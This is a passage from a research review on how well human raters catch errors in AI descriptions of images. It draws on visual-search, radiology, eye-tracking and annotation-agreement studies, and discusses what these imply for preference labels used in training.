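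Some of the effect, however, may come from repeating the same keypress. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who press the "absent" key repeatedly can start pressing it too quickly. This part of the effect probably doesn't carry over to raters who choose between two answers, because they have no "absent" key and the better answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

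It is also unclear whether visual hallucinations are rare enough to produce the rare-target effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease. Errors in AI answers have been far more frequent. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. Then about 40% of answers with ten claims contain at least one error, and a rater who reads whole answers would see errors often. If the chance per claim falls to 0.5%, only about 5% of answers contain one. By this reasoning, the rare-target effect should be small for raters of weak models and larger for raters of strong ones.

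The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help. Having two people search together didn't help either, so adding a second rater may not solve the problem. The only remedy that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also raised false alarms, so it may have changed people's response criterion more than their sensitivity.

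Golden questions resemble this remedy but may help less than hoped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a version for mammography and found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Incentives look slightly more promising. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets were rewarded unequally than when all were rewarded equally, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. A bonus for catching rare errors might therefore help raters but not fully make up for the errors' rarity.

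### Looking without noticing, and stopping too soon

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists five lung scans each, with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules per scan. One scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images, and that 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Training seems to have helped slightly, since four radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the novices did. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, which reports that comparison, argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss the unexpected.

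This result applies less to raters than it may seem to. The gorilla had nothing to do with the radiologists' task, and nobody had told them to look for one. A visual hallucination is named in the answer, so a rater who reads "silver laptop" knows what to look for and roughly where.

Missing the gorilla is a better model for missing an omission. If two descriptions of the cat on the laptop both leave out that the charger is smoking, a rater could check every claim, find them all true and never notice the smoke, because nothing in the text directs attention to it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on radiology in which people searched for abnormalities in images that also contained something unexpected. In some, the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass, so those studies are closer to omissions that would matter to a user.

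The same review notes that radiologists who find one abnormality can become less likely to notice others. A rater could similarly find the silver laptop error, choose the other answer and move on. This saves time and usually does no harm if the other answer has no errors. But if the other answer contains two worse errors, the label depends on which error the rater found first. Stopping early would also weaken the incentive described by the break-even calculation, because once an answer contains one error that raters are likely to notice, further false claims add little to the expected penalty.

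The evidence for early stopping is mixed. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which finding a first target did not reduce accuracy on the next, although one of them used the standard method for producing that drop. In the first experiment, people missed more targets when they knew only the target's category than when they knew the specific target.

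That difference may matter more for raters than the order in which errors turn up. "Find anything wrong with this description" gives the rater only a category of target, while "is the laptop silver?" gives a specific one. Checking an answer claim by claim turns the first task into a series of the second, but it takes more time. Similarly, radiologists learn to look for findings outside the main purpose of an exam and may follow set search strategies to do so, as Wu and Wolfe point out. Crowdworkers with a page of instructions generally have no such training.

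### Fluent sentences and photographs that prove nothing

Readers overlook false words too. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it depends on the wrong name being close in meaning to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so the question feels right and the reader answers it without noticing the error.

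The Moses question involves no picture, and people already had the evidence in memory. A rater could make a similar mistake when an answer wrongly describes a laptop as silver. Silver is a common color for laptops, so the word seems as plausible as "Moses" does in a question about the Bible. "Purple" would probably send more raters back to the photograph. If this is right, raters miss some errors because they never doubt the word, and they would miss the same errors when checking against a written description.

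Readers may also fail to notice something in the document itself. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) adapted the gorilla experiment to text. They asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced exam finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers say nobody had studied this kind of blindness in written radiology reports before. Their experiment compares two kinds of out-of-place text with each other, so it can't show whether physicians miss more in a report than in a scan.

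A picture can also affect belief without supplying any evidence. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people short claims, some next to a photograph that was related to the subject but didn't show whether the claim was true. For instance, a picture of macadamia nuts doesn't show which other plants they are related to. People were more likely to judge a claim true when it came with a photograph, and later experiments have found the same. Uninformative words about the subject had a similar effect. A common explanation is that the photograph makes the claim easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

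Raters are in a different position because their image usually shows whether a claim is true. The effect should disappear for a rater who checks the laptop's color and sees that it is black. It could still influence someone who glances at the photograph, sees a cat on a laptop and feels that the whole description fits. It could also matter for claims that the image can't settle, such as the breed of the cat's parents or the name of a park. For those claims, the picture is as uninformative as the one of macadamia nuts, but the rater may not notice.

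### Judging a system that could not see color

Few laboratory experiments have asked people to judge AI answers about images. In one, *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) had small vision-language models answer questions about photographs and computer-generated scenes, in either full color or grayscale. Raters always saw the color version and did not know that the models had sometimes received grayscale. The researchers kept only items that the models got right in color and wrong in grayscale, so they knew that each error came from the missing color.

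The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Half saw only the system's answers, while the rest also saw an explanation the system had written. For each of 32 items, participants first said whether the answer was correct, then rated the system's grasp of colors, shapes, materials and the general scene, as well as its overall competence.

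| Judgment of the answer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked as wrong | 88% | 90% |
| Wrong answers marked as correct | 8% | 7% |
| Right answers marked as wrong | 6% | 5% |
| Right answers marked as correct | 88% | 92% |

The remaining responses were "I don't know". These percentages follow from the counts that Sieker and colleagues report, and they are among the more direct measurements of how accurately paid participants check AI answers against a picture. Participants did well, with a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.7 without explanations and 3.0 with them if "I don't know" counts as not flagging the answer. The difference in correctness judgments between the groups was not statistically significant. Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements, since one question asks what season a photograph shows.

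This is close to a best case, however. The answers were short, and each had one thing to check. The researchers asked whether the answer was correct, which made it hard to respond without looking at the picture. Half the answers were wrong, so participants had reason to check. A rater who compares two long descriptions has none of these advantages.

When the system's answer was wrong, adding an explanation raised average ratings of its competence by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, though they stayed low, at around 2. Ratings of its ability to recognize colors also rose, even though it had no color information. Sieker and colleagues had hoped that explanations would reveal this fault, but the explanations often hid it because the models could guess colors from the question. Asked whether a scene had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, a model given only a gray image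 answered yes and mentioned "a large yellow shiny cylinder".

People rated these explanations as fairly fluent (median 4 out of 5) but inconsistent with the image (median 1). They could tell that the answer was wrong and that the reason didn't match the picture, yet they still gave the system more credit than people who saw only the wrong answer. If preference raters similarly notice errors but discount them, they would prefer a wrong answer with a fluent justification to an equally wrong answer without one, and the reward model would learn to score fluent justifications higher.

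In the study by Sieker and colleagues, when the system's answer was right, explanations raised average competence ratings for two combinations of model and dataset and lowered them for the other two, in one case from 4.5 to 3.7. The researchers attribute that drop to one model's poorer explanations. These results don't quite support their conclusion that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. They fit a narrower reading better, that an explanation gives people something else to judge, which raises ratings when the answer is plainly wrong but can lower them when it is right.

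### Choosing between news captions

Jiang, Dale and Lu (2025), in *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, studied a choice between two texts, like the one preference raters make. They took 136 Voice of America news photographs, each with a journalist's caption, and had GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, write another caption of about 25 words. In one experiment, 192 undergraduates picked the caption they would use if they were journalists. In a second, another 186 tried to identify the AI's caption. In both experiments, some students saw only the photograph and others also saw the news article. GPT-4V was given the article only when the students were.

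Students chose the AI's caption 53% of the time without the article, which is about chance, and 61% of the time with it. They were also worse at spotting the AI when they had the article. They mistook the AI's caption for the journalist's in about half of cases with the article, compared with 29% without it.

The researchers then examined which caption features were associated with people's preferences. They used CLIPScore, an automatic estimate of the similarity between an image and a text, to measure how well each caption matched its photograph. A caption that scored one standard deviation higher had about 27% higher odds of being preferred. A caption that was one standard deviation longer had about 54% higher odds, even though the prompt had kept the AI's captions close to the journalists' average length.

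That doesn't prove that students liked length for its own sake, because the researchers did not vary length experimentally and a longer caption may have given readers more information. CLIPScore is a crude measure that can miss a wrong color or count, so the picture's true influence may be larger than measured.

How much the students used the picture depended on the question. When they tried to detect AI, a better match with the image barely affected their choices, changing the odds by about 4%. They relied on the wording instead, often wrongly. Captions with more past-tense language were more likely to come from journalists, but students were slightly more likely to attribute them to the AI. Similar students looking at the same photographs paid more attention to the image for one question than for the other. If developers' rating instructions asked explicitly about accuracy, raters might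 use the picture more than the students did for either question.

Jiang and colleagues didn't ask that question, and the students couldn't have answered it for many of the captions. A news caption often says who is in the picture and where, which a student can't confirm from the photograph without recognizing the person or the place. The students were also choosing a caption to publish, and a journalist has good reasons to prefer an informative one. Their choices are evidence of which captions people prefer, and only indirectly of whether people catch false ones.

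### The same claim with different evidence

None of these experiments gives people the same claim and changes only whether the evidence is a picture or text, so they can't show whether pictures are harder to check. Jiang and colleagues come near it, since some students had an article to consult and others didn't. But the students with the article also had the photograph, and they judged different AI captions because the AI had the article too. The change from 53% to 61% could come from the students having the article, from better captions, or from both.

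In older research, Tversky found that people compare a picture with a pictorial code faster than with a verbal one, which suggests that converting between formats takes time. If so, a written claim should be a little quicker to check against a written source than against a photograph. But the form of the claim varied in that research, while the evidence was always a picture. The finding also concerns speed with very simple materials, and a rater who is a fraction of a second slower may be just as accurate.

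The missing experiment would be hard to run. One group could check "the laptop is silver" against the photograph of the cat, and another against a written description of the scene. If the description says the laptop is black, readers don't have to judge the color themselves, and text will seem much easier to check against. If it leaves the color out, they can't check the claim. The experimenter could include the color among a page of other details, but then the result would depend on the length of the page.

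A fairer experiment would first measure how long people take to find the relevant evidence when told exactly what to look for, then use pictures and texts matched on that time. It would use long answers with few false claims and pay people per comparison, as developers do. If people still caught fewer errors with the pictures, the format itself would be a likely cause. If they caught as many errors with both, the time needed to find the evidence would explain why images are hard to check, and a page of dense prose could be as hard to check as a crowded photograph.

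## Eye and mouse tracking: where raters look before they decide

A recording of a rater's eyes might show whether a rater who missed the silver laptop ever looked at it, which a label can't show. Researchers have recorded how people read pairs of AI answers to text questions, how they choose between AI-generated pictures, and how radiologists divide their attention between an X-ray and a report. There appear to be no published gaze recordings of people comparing written answers about an image, so any claim about where those raters look is an inference from other tasks.

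### What a recording measures

The eyes move in jumps, called saccades, with short pauses between them, called fixations. People take in almost all detail during the pauses. An eye tracker estimates where on the screen the eyes are aimed, and software groups nearby points into fixations. Researchers then divide the screen into areas, such as a prompt and two answers, and add up the lengths of the fixations in each area to get its dwell time.

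Estimates of where a rater is looking are never exact, and webcams are less precise than laboratory trackers. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a laboratory tracker with an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. That is precise enough to show whether a rater is looking at an image or the text beside it, and probably at a laptop or the cat on top of it, but perhaps not at the cat's chest or its belly.

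Mouse tracking needs no camera. The screen shows blurred text and reveals only the words near the cursor, so the cursor's path shows what a person could have read and in what order. In earlier psychological experiments, this method detected many of the same reading effects as eye tracking. However, moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, which could make people read more slowly and go back to earlier words less often.

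Neither eye tracking nor mouse tracking can show that someone checked a claim. In an eye-tracking study of chest X-rays that Wu and Wolfe review, the radiologists had looked at nearly everything they missed. Of the misses, 58% were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors, and very few were search errors.

People can also see things without looking straight at them. *Errors in visual search* points out that someone fixating two degrees away from a letter may be able to identify it if it stands out, but not if it is faint. Similarly, a rater whose eyes never leave the cat might still see that the laptop is black. In Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *HumanVQA*, people saw images for 80 milliseconds, generally too briefly to move their eyes, and still got 67% of two-choice questions right, compared with 50% for guessing.

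### How raters read two answers

The most detailed record of raters at work is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. It covers 1,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Three people judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The 300 participants, all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, each received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or at most 30 cents per comparison, about what Sun and colleagues paid for judgments of image answers. The prompts averaged 84 words and the answers about 136, and participants had to move the cursor over the blurred text to read it.

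In 54% of trials, raters returned to the prompt or an answer after leaving it, counting only visits of at least a second. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Viewing the prompt and both answers once takes two moves, and raters averaged 2.47, so most made little more than a single pass.

Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming their choice before submitting. Re-reading an answer can show raters that it rambles or contradicts itself, but they need to check the image to see that it gives the wrong color for a laptop.

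Raters also tended to skip the ends of answers. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose. Raters with the same habit could miss errors in image answers, since the later claims in a caption can be the least accurate, as *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* found for one model.

Agreement between raters was weak. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. With two equally common labels, this means two raters agree a little over 62% of the time.

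Raters who read less did not disagree more. Those who agreed with each other held the cursor over 58% of the words for at least 160 milliseconds, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. Neither group was likely to reach 100%, because readers pass quickly over words like "the". De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the labels. Raters may mostly skim when one answer is plainly worse and there is little reason to finish it.

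Raters can agree with each other even if they all stop reading before a false final sentence, and the study had no answer key for checking the facts in the answers.

The results on re-reading are also hard to turn into advice. Raters who agreed re-read more often, but those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often. Disagreeing raters also made slightly more moves (2.56 compared with 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315). The most likely reason is that people both hesitate and disagree more when the two answers are close in quality. If so, telling raters to re-read more would not necessarily improve their labels.

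At those speeds, reading two answers of average length takes about a minute and a half. An image rater paid 30 cents at a rate of $9 an hour has two minutes, which would leave about half a minute for the picture. Raters probably have more time than that, because using the mouse slows people down, as some participants in a pilot complained. Still, reading alone can take up much of the time raters are paid for.

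### What a long look means

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record where 24 people looked as they judged answers to text prompts. There were 360 prompts, each with two answers that averaged 58 words each. Participants never fixated on about half of the words, close to the PreferRead figure despite the different recording method.

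Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers (about a fifth of a standard deviation). The "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, and the participants may have preferred some of those answers. They may also have spent longer simply because worse answers were harder to read. The study can't show how often people want to check the prompt again, because the prompt appeared on its own screen before the answers.

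In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could infer people's preferences from their behavior instead of asking for labels. Their 59 crowdworkers chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked AI models questions, and rated the answers while a website recorded their mouse activity and, through their webcams, their gaze. In 695 cases, they compared two answers side by side. The further they read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

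On average, raters gave more attention to the early part of an answer, but individuals differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the answer. The mouse followed the eyes closely for long answers, which raters had to scroll, but only weakly for short ones. This weak match is less of a problem for PreferRead, where raters had to move the mouse to read.

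Models given only the text correctly predicted which answer a person preferred about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze signals raised this to 64%. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful signals using all their data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. With all the signals included, accuracy was 61%.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small models on predicted preferences. When the predictions came from text alone, an AI judge rated the models' answers 0.12 points higher on a ten-point scale than before this training. Adding mouse movements raised the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze as well lowered it to 0.19, perhaps because webcam recordings are noisy.

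These gains suggest that reading behavior contains information about what people like, but not necessarily about what is true. According to Chang and colleagues, the models' answers usually had no errors that would be obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic, and an invented detail can hold a reader's attention as well as a real one. A developer who used the same signals for image answers would reward whatever people keep reading, whether or not they looked at the picture.

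A long look is therefore ambiguous. Raters looked longer at disfavored answers in one study and at preferred answers in the other, but the studies measured looking time differently. A reader can spend more time per word on a short, confusing answer but more time overall on a long, interesting one. For an image rater, a long look at "silver laptop" might mean doubt, interest or just slow reading.

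### From the prompt to the picture

PreferRead raters went back to the prompt in only about a quarter of trials. The prompt in a text task is similar to the image in an image task, since the answers respond to it, so raters of image answers might return to the image about as rarely. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Raters probably look back at an image more often than they reread a prompt. Most prompts are easy to remember, and someone who has read a question about flavorings for beef patties doesn't need to read it again to judge the answers. A photograph contains far more than a person can remember, so each new claim about it gives the rater a reason to look again. A rater can confirm the color of a laptop in well under a second, and PreferRead would not have counted such a short look.

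An interface may put the picture above two long answers, so a rater has to scroll up to see it. A rater who formed an impression of the scene at the start may also feel no need to look again, especially if the description sounds right.

How often people look back can depend heavily on the pace of the task. *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension* tracked people's eyes as they checked sentences about where one object was relative to another. When they had to respond quickly, while still taking in the sentence, they looked back at the object whose position the sentence described in 21% of trials. When they responded after the sentence had ended, they looked back at it in 91%. A rate measured on unhurried volunteers could therefore be a poor guide to raters who earn more by working faster.

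In the main *HumanVQA* experiment, 100 people recruited online answered two-choice questions about images. They got 75.8% right when they could study the image for as long as they liked but saw the question only after it had gone, and 81.0% right when they read the question first. The first condition resembles rating an answer without looking back at the image, so the difference gives some idea of how much accuracy raters lose by doing that.

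That gap understates the difference in what people knew, because people who guess on a two-choice question are right half the time. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, people knew the answer to about 52% of the questions in the first case and 62% in the second.

People often answer incorrectly even when they know the question before they look. On V*, a benchmark that tests small details in large images, accuracy was 60.6% when people read the question before seeing the image and 51.7% when they read it afterwards. Kang and colleagues did not let people zoom, and suggest that some of the details may have been too small to see. They also used a webcam to track the gaze of twenty further participants, who did the task in person. These participants focused more on the relevant parts of the image when they had read the question first, though the researchers call the gaze data coarse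 and preliminary. All these people were answering questions themselves, whereas a rater who has already read that the laptop is silver may look less critically.

In the most closely related gaze study, Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded 30 people as they each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images for a text prompt. Participants took an average of 11 seconds per choice and spent about 4.4 of those seconds looking at the images. Their gaze was evenly split between the images at first, then shifted during the last second toward the one they would choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image in about 80% of choices.

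People who reported low confidence switched between the images 0.38 times per second, compared with 0.31 for those who reported high confidence. This resembles the back-and-forth reading that accompanied disagreement in PreferRead. A developer might use such switching to find labels worth collecting again, but it wouldn't identify a rater who confidently prefers a false description.

Participants in this task chose between pictures, whereas someone rating answers about an image uses the picture as evidence. The researchers also gave no criteria for choosing, removed existing image pairs with severe flaws, and did not analyze which parts of the images people looked at. The study offers evidence on how gaze relates to preference and confidence, but little on how carefully people check.

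### Reading a caption and writing one

Where people look in a picture also depends on what they want to know. For *Cross-Modal Coherence Relations Inform Eye-gaze Patterns During Comprehension & Production*, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tracked the gaze of 20 people with a headset or a webcam. In one task, participants wrote several kinds of caption for the same image.

For a photograph of a jockey on a horse jumping a hedge, the researchers ranked the parts of the scene by how long each person looked at them. The rankings depended on the kind of caption (p = 0.003). When people had to describe what was visible, the hedge always came last. When they had to say when, where or how the photograph was taken, they paid more attention to the surroundings, such as the sky, which can suggest the time of day. The time spent on any single part did not differ significantly between the kinds of caption.

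The reading task was more like a rater's job, but its results were weaker. Participants read a caption and labeled how it related to the image, such as describing what was visible or telling a story about it. The time they spent on the image differed between examples, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07). In one comparison, the images also differed in content.

The study used only about ten images, and no one in it judged whether a caption was true. It offers some support for the idea that rating instructions can change which parts of a picture raters inspect. If so, the same rater might look at different parts of an image when asked "Which answer is more helpful?" than when asked "Which answer has fewer errors?"

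### When an AI has already written the report

Radiologists who correct an AI's draft report do work much like checking an AI answer against a picture. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight readers report on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The readers first typed a report in their own words, then filled in a template in a second session, and finally corrected a template that an AI had filled in. Four readers were medical students or early trainees, and the other four had finished their training in reading X-rays but were not yet board-certified.

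| Measure (average per X-ray, except agreement) | Own words | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time, all readers | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Fixation time on X-ray, less experienced | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Fixation time on report, less experienced | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Fixation time on X-ray, more experienced | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Fixation time on report, more experienced | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |
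| Agreement with expert panel (κ), all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The image's share of fixation time rose from 61% to 70% with the empty template, but readers spent fewer seconds looking at it. Less experienced readers spent 69% less time looking at the X-ray when they corrected the AI's template than when they wrote their own report. Khoobi and colleagues' conclusion that templates guide attention toward the image is therefore true only of the image's share of fixation time.

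Their accuracy rose anyway because the AI was good. On its own, it agreed with the expert panel more closely (κ = 0.81) than the readers did with its help, so their corrections made its reports worse on average. Six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it, which may explain why they overrode it. Looking less can be harmless when the draft is usually right, but raters are there to catch the cases where it is wrong, and an average over all findings can hide whether they do.

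The AI may not be why readers looked less at the X-rays either. Much of the drop occurred with the empty template, and the further change when the AI filled it in was not statistically significant for any eye-tracking measure. Every reader also did the three sessions in the same order, at least two weeks apart, so practice may explain part of the change.

The template also led readers to concentrate on the regions it covered and pay less attention to others, such as the tops of the lungs. A written answer might affect where a rater looks in the same way.

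### When the marks are wrong

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested false suggestions directly, though with only three radiologists. The radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. In the first session, boxes marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists believed an AI had placed them. The researchers had actually arranged the boxes so that 80% of the lesions had a correct box and 80% of the lesion-free images had none. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

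When a box was correct, radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered an extra 10.5 percentage points of the lung area. Part of the extra time may come from unfamiliarity, since everyone saw the boxes in the first session. An appendix lists the interpretation times for the two sessions the other way around, but the main results are more plausible because a box should help people find a lesion sooner.

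Wrong boxes affected the three radiologists very differently. On 12 lesion-free images, one radiologist was right 7 times without boxes and only twice when a false box was shown. The other two were right all 12 times without boxes, and 11 and 10 times with them. When a lesion had no box and nothing else was marked, the first radiologist fell from 8 correct out of 12 to 2, while the other two did slightly better than when they worked without boxes.

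This radiologist was also the quickest on correctly marked images, with a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 13.2 and 14.6 for the others, and looked at the least lung area. This is consistent with the idea that people who search less rely more on the AI, but one person and a few dozen images can't establish that. Because the main gaze analysis included only images with correct boxes, it can't show whether this radiologist studied the false boxes and mistook their contents for lesions, or accepted them after a glance.

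## Annotation studies: how often raters agree and err on image and text claims

Researchers who build tests of hallucination detection pay people to find the errors in thousands of AI answers. Preference raters would ideally look for errors too, but they only have to say which answer they prefer. Raters whose whole job is finding errors have a reason to look at the picture every time, so their labels are probably better. There is seldom an independent answer key, so most of these studies report how often raters agree with each other.

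### What agreement can show

Suppose two raters check the same 100 sentences about photographs, and each marks 10 as false. Both mark four of the same sentences, and each marks six that the other accepts. Both accept the remaining 84, so they agree on 88 sentences.

That sounds impressive, but most of the agreement is about sentences that neither rater doubted. Two raters who each picked 10 sentences at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters get beyond this chance level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

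$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes much the same correction and also works for more than two raters.

Some researchers instead set the chance level for a yes-or-no question at 50%, however often raters say yes. This "free-marginal" version gives (0.88 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.76 for the same labels. Both figures are valid, but the first mainly reflects how well the raters pick out the same false sentences, while the second also counts their agreement on the true ones.

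Raters can have a high agreement score and still give wrong labels. For example, two raters who never look at the picture and always prefer the longer answer will agree on every pair. If the longer answer is on the left in half of 100 pairs, their kappa is 1. If the shorter answer is more accurate in 40 of those pairs, both raters label all 40 wrong.

We can learn more about accuracy from disagreement, because when two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree about 30% of sentences, their error rates average at least 15%, and more if both are wrong about any of the others.

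### Three raters for each answer

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, split equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three raters checked each answer. The raters, mostly European university students, earned about €15 an hour and each handled about 1,250 answers over a month. They highlighted the words that were wrong and labeled each error as invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other.

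Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers. People wrote the other 1,600, imitating the style of AI models and planting a mistake in each. The researchers chose half of the model-written answers at random and had an AI judge preselect the rest to get a better mix of errors. Many of the images and questions came from collections meant to provoke errors, with pictures of three-legged cats or questions about things the picture doesn't show.

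| What raters had to agree on | Random model answers | Preselected model answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an error (free-marginal alpha) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Type of the first error, all answers (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type of the first error, where all three raters found one (alpha) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

One table in the paper's appendix seems to have two column headings swapped, so the figures for error types follow the column order that fits the paper's other tables.

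An alpha of 0.41 on this scale means that two raters agreed about 70% of the time on whether a random answer contained an error. If every answer has one right label, the raters mislabeled at least about 15% of these answers on average. For human-written answers they agreed almost 79% of the time, which puts the minimum at about 11%. Some disagreements were presumably about the rules rather than the picture, so these minimums don't strictly apply to visual mistakes.

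Raters agreed less about exactly which words were wrong. The measure was the number of characters both raters marked, divided by the number at least one of them marked. It averaged 0.42 for preselected answers, or 0.31 when agreement also required choosing the same type of error.

One French answer describes a black sheep grazing with its head lowered. All three raters marked the black sheep as an invention, so the picture apparently has no such animal. The instructions said to mark as little as possible, but one rater marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer stretches and the third marked the entire answer. Their marks overlap by about 0.6 on average. All three noticed the error but disagreed about how to mark it, and that disagreement would not affect a preference label.

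Raters can also notice the same error and classify it differently. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints an English answer with the claim that the Arabic writing on a protest banner includes a fraction and an equation. All three raters marked this claim, but two chose "other" and one chose misread text.

Differences between languages depended on what the raters had to agree on, as these figures for model-written answers show.

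| Language | Whether there is an error (alpha) | Type of the first error, all answers (alpha) | Overlap of marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| English | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

French raters agreed least about whether an answer contained an error, but they overlapped more than English raters in the words they marked. Each language had its own group of 11 or 12 raters, and the models wrote different answers in each language. The French results may therefore be due more to those raters or answers than to the language.

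### Why planted errors are easier to agree on

Raters agreed more on human-written answers, most likely because the writers' errors were easier to judge. Mickus and colleagues told the writers that a rater must be able to find the mistake from the image, without searching the web. They also asked for only one type of mistake per answer.

Models follow no such rule, and many of their claims are borderline. Under SHEEP's instructions, raters should count a claim as an error if the image can't confirm it, such as a claim that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand, but they should accept that a street is in Paris if the Eiffel Tower is behind it. In less clear cases, raters have to judge how strongly the image supports the claim, and careful raters can disagree.

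Part of the gap may come from the statistic. Nearly all the human-written answers should contain an error, and raters who usually say "yes" will often agree. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 80% of answers without checking them would agree 68% of the time, which gives a free-marginal alpha of 0.36. This can't explain the whole difference, because raters also agreed more about the type of error, for which the researchers used the ordinary chance correction.

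The mix of errors may also affect how easily raters can classify them. Writers aimed for equal numbers of inventions, mischaracterizations, misread texts and miscounts, but the AI judge reported far fewer of the last two types in the model answers. Raters most often confused inventions with mischaracterizations, so a set with more misread texts and miscounts should be easier to classify.

The human-written answers were also easier for a model called Gemma 3, which gave the same label as at least one rater for 66% of them, compared with 46% to 57% of the answers from each of the five models. A developer who makes golden questions by planting errors should therefore expect raters to do better on those questions than on the errors that models make themselves.

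Raters sometimes marked nothing wrong even when errors had been planted. Mickus and colleagues note that people often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and acknowledge limits to how subtle a judgment raters can be expected to make. In some of these cases, raters probably just missed the errors, even though finding them was their only task.

The same research group used SHEEP for a public contest, SHROOM-Visions, in which 27 teams submitted AI systems that predict which characters raters will mark. For the best systems, the correlation between the predictions and the share of raters who marked each character averaged 0.58 across the four languages. When systems also had to predict the type of error, the correlation averaged 0.46.

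The best systems' overlap with the raters' marks averaged 0.51, higher than the raters' overlap with one another. This doesn't show that the systems were better, because Vázquez and colleagues compared each system with all the characters that any rater had marked, and gave it a full score when neither the system nor the raters marked anything.

### How often recent models err

M-HalDetect (2023), an early dataset of this kind, contains detailed human labels for one model's descriptions of images. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) adapted its labels for a much larger collection of 104,300 sentences. Most describe existing pictures, and about 11,000 are prompts paired with AI-generated images. Raters marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. They used "unknown" when they couldn't judge the sentence from the image, for example because an object was too small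 or the sentence mentioned a smell. The published total excludes these sentences.

The researchers first tested five raters on 100 images and kept those who did well. They then checked each rater's work in batches of about 200 images and sent poor batches back. Finally, they combined the raters' votes, giving more weight to trusted raters. The researchers themselves reviewed any sentence that one trusted rater or two other raters had marked as incorrect, because they considered errors harder to label reliably than correct sentences.

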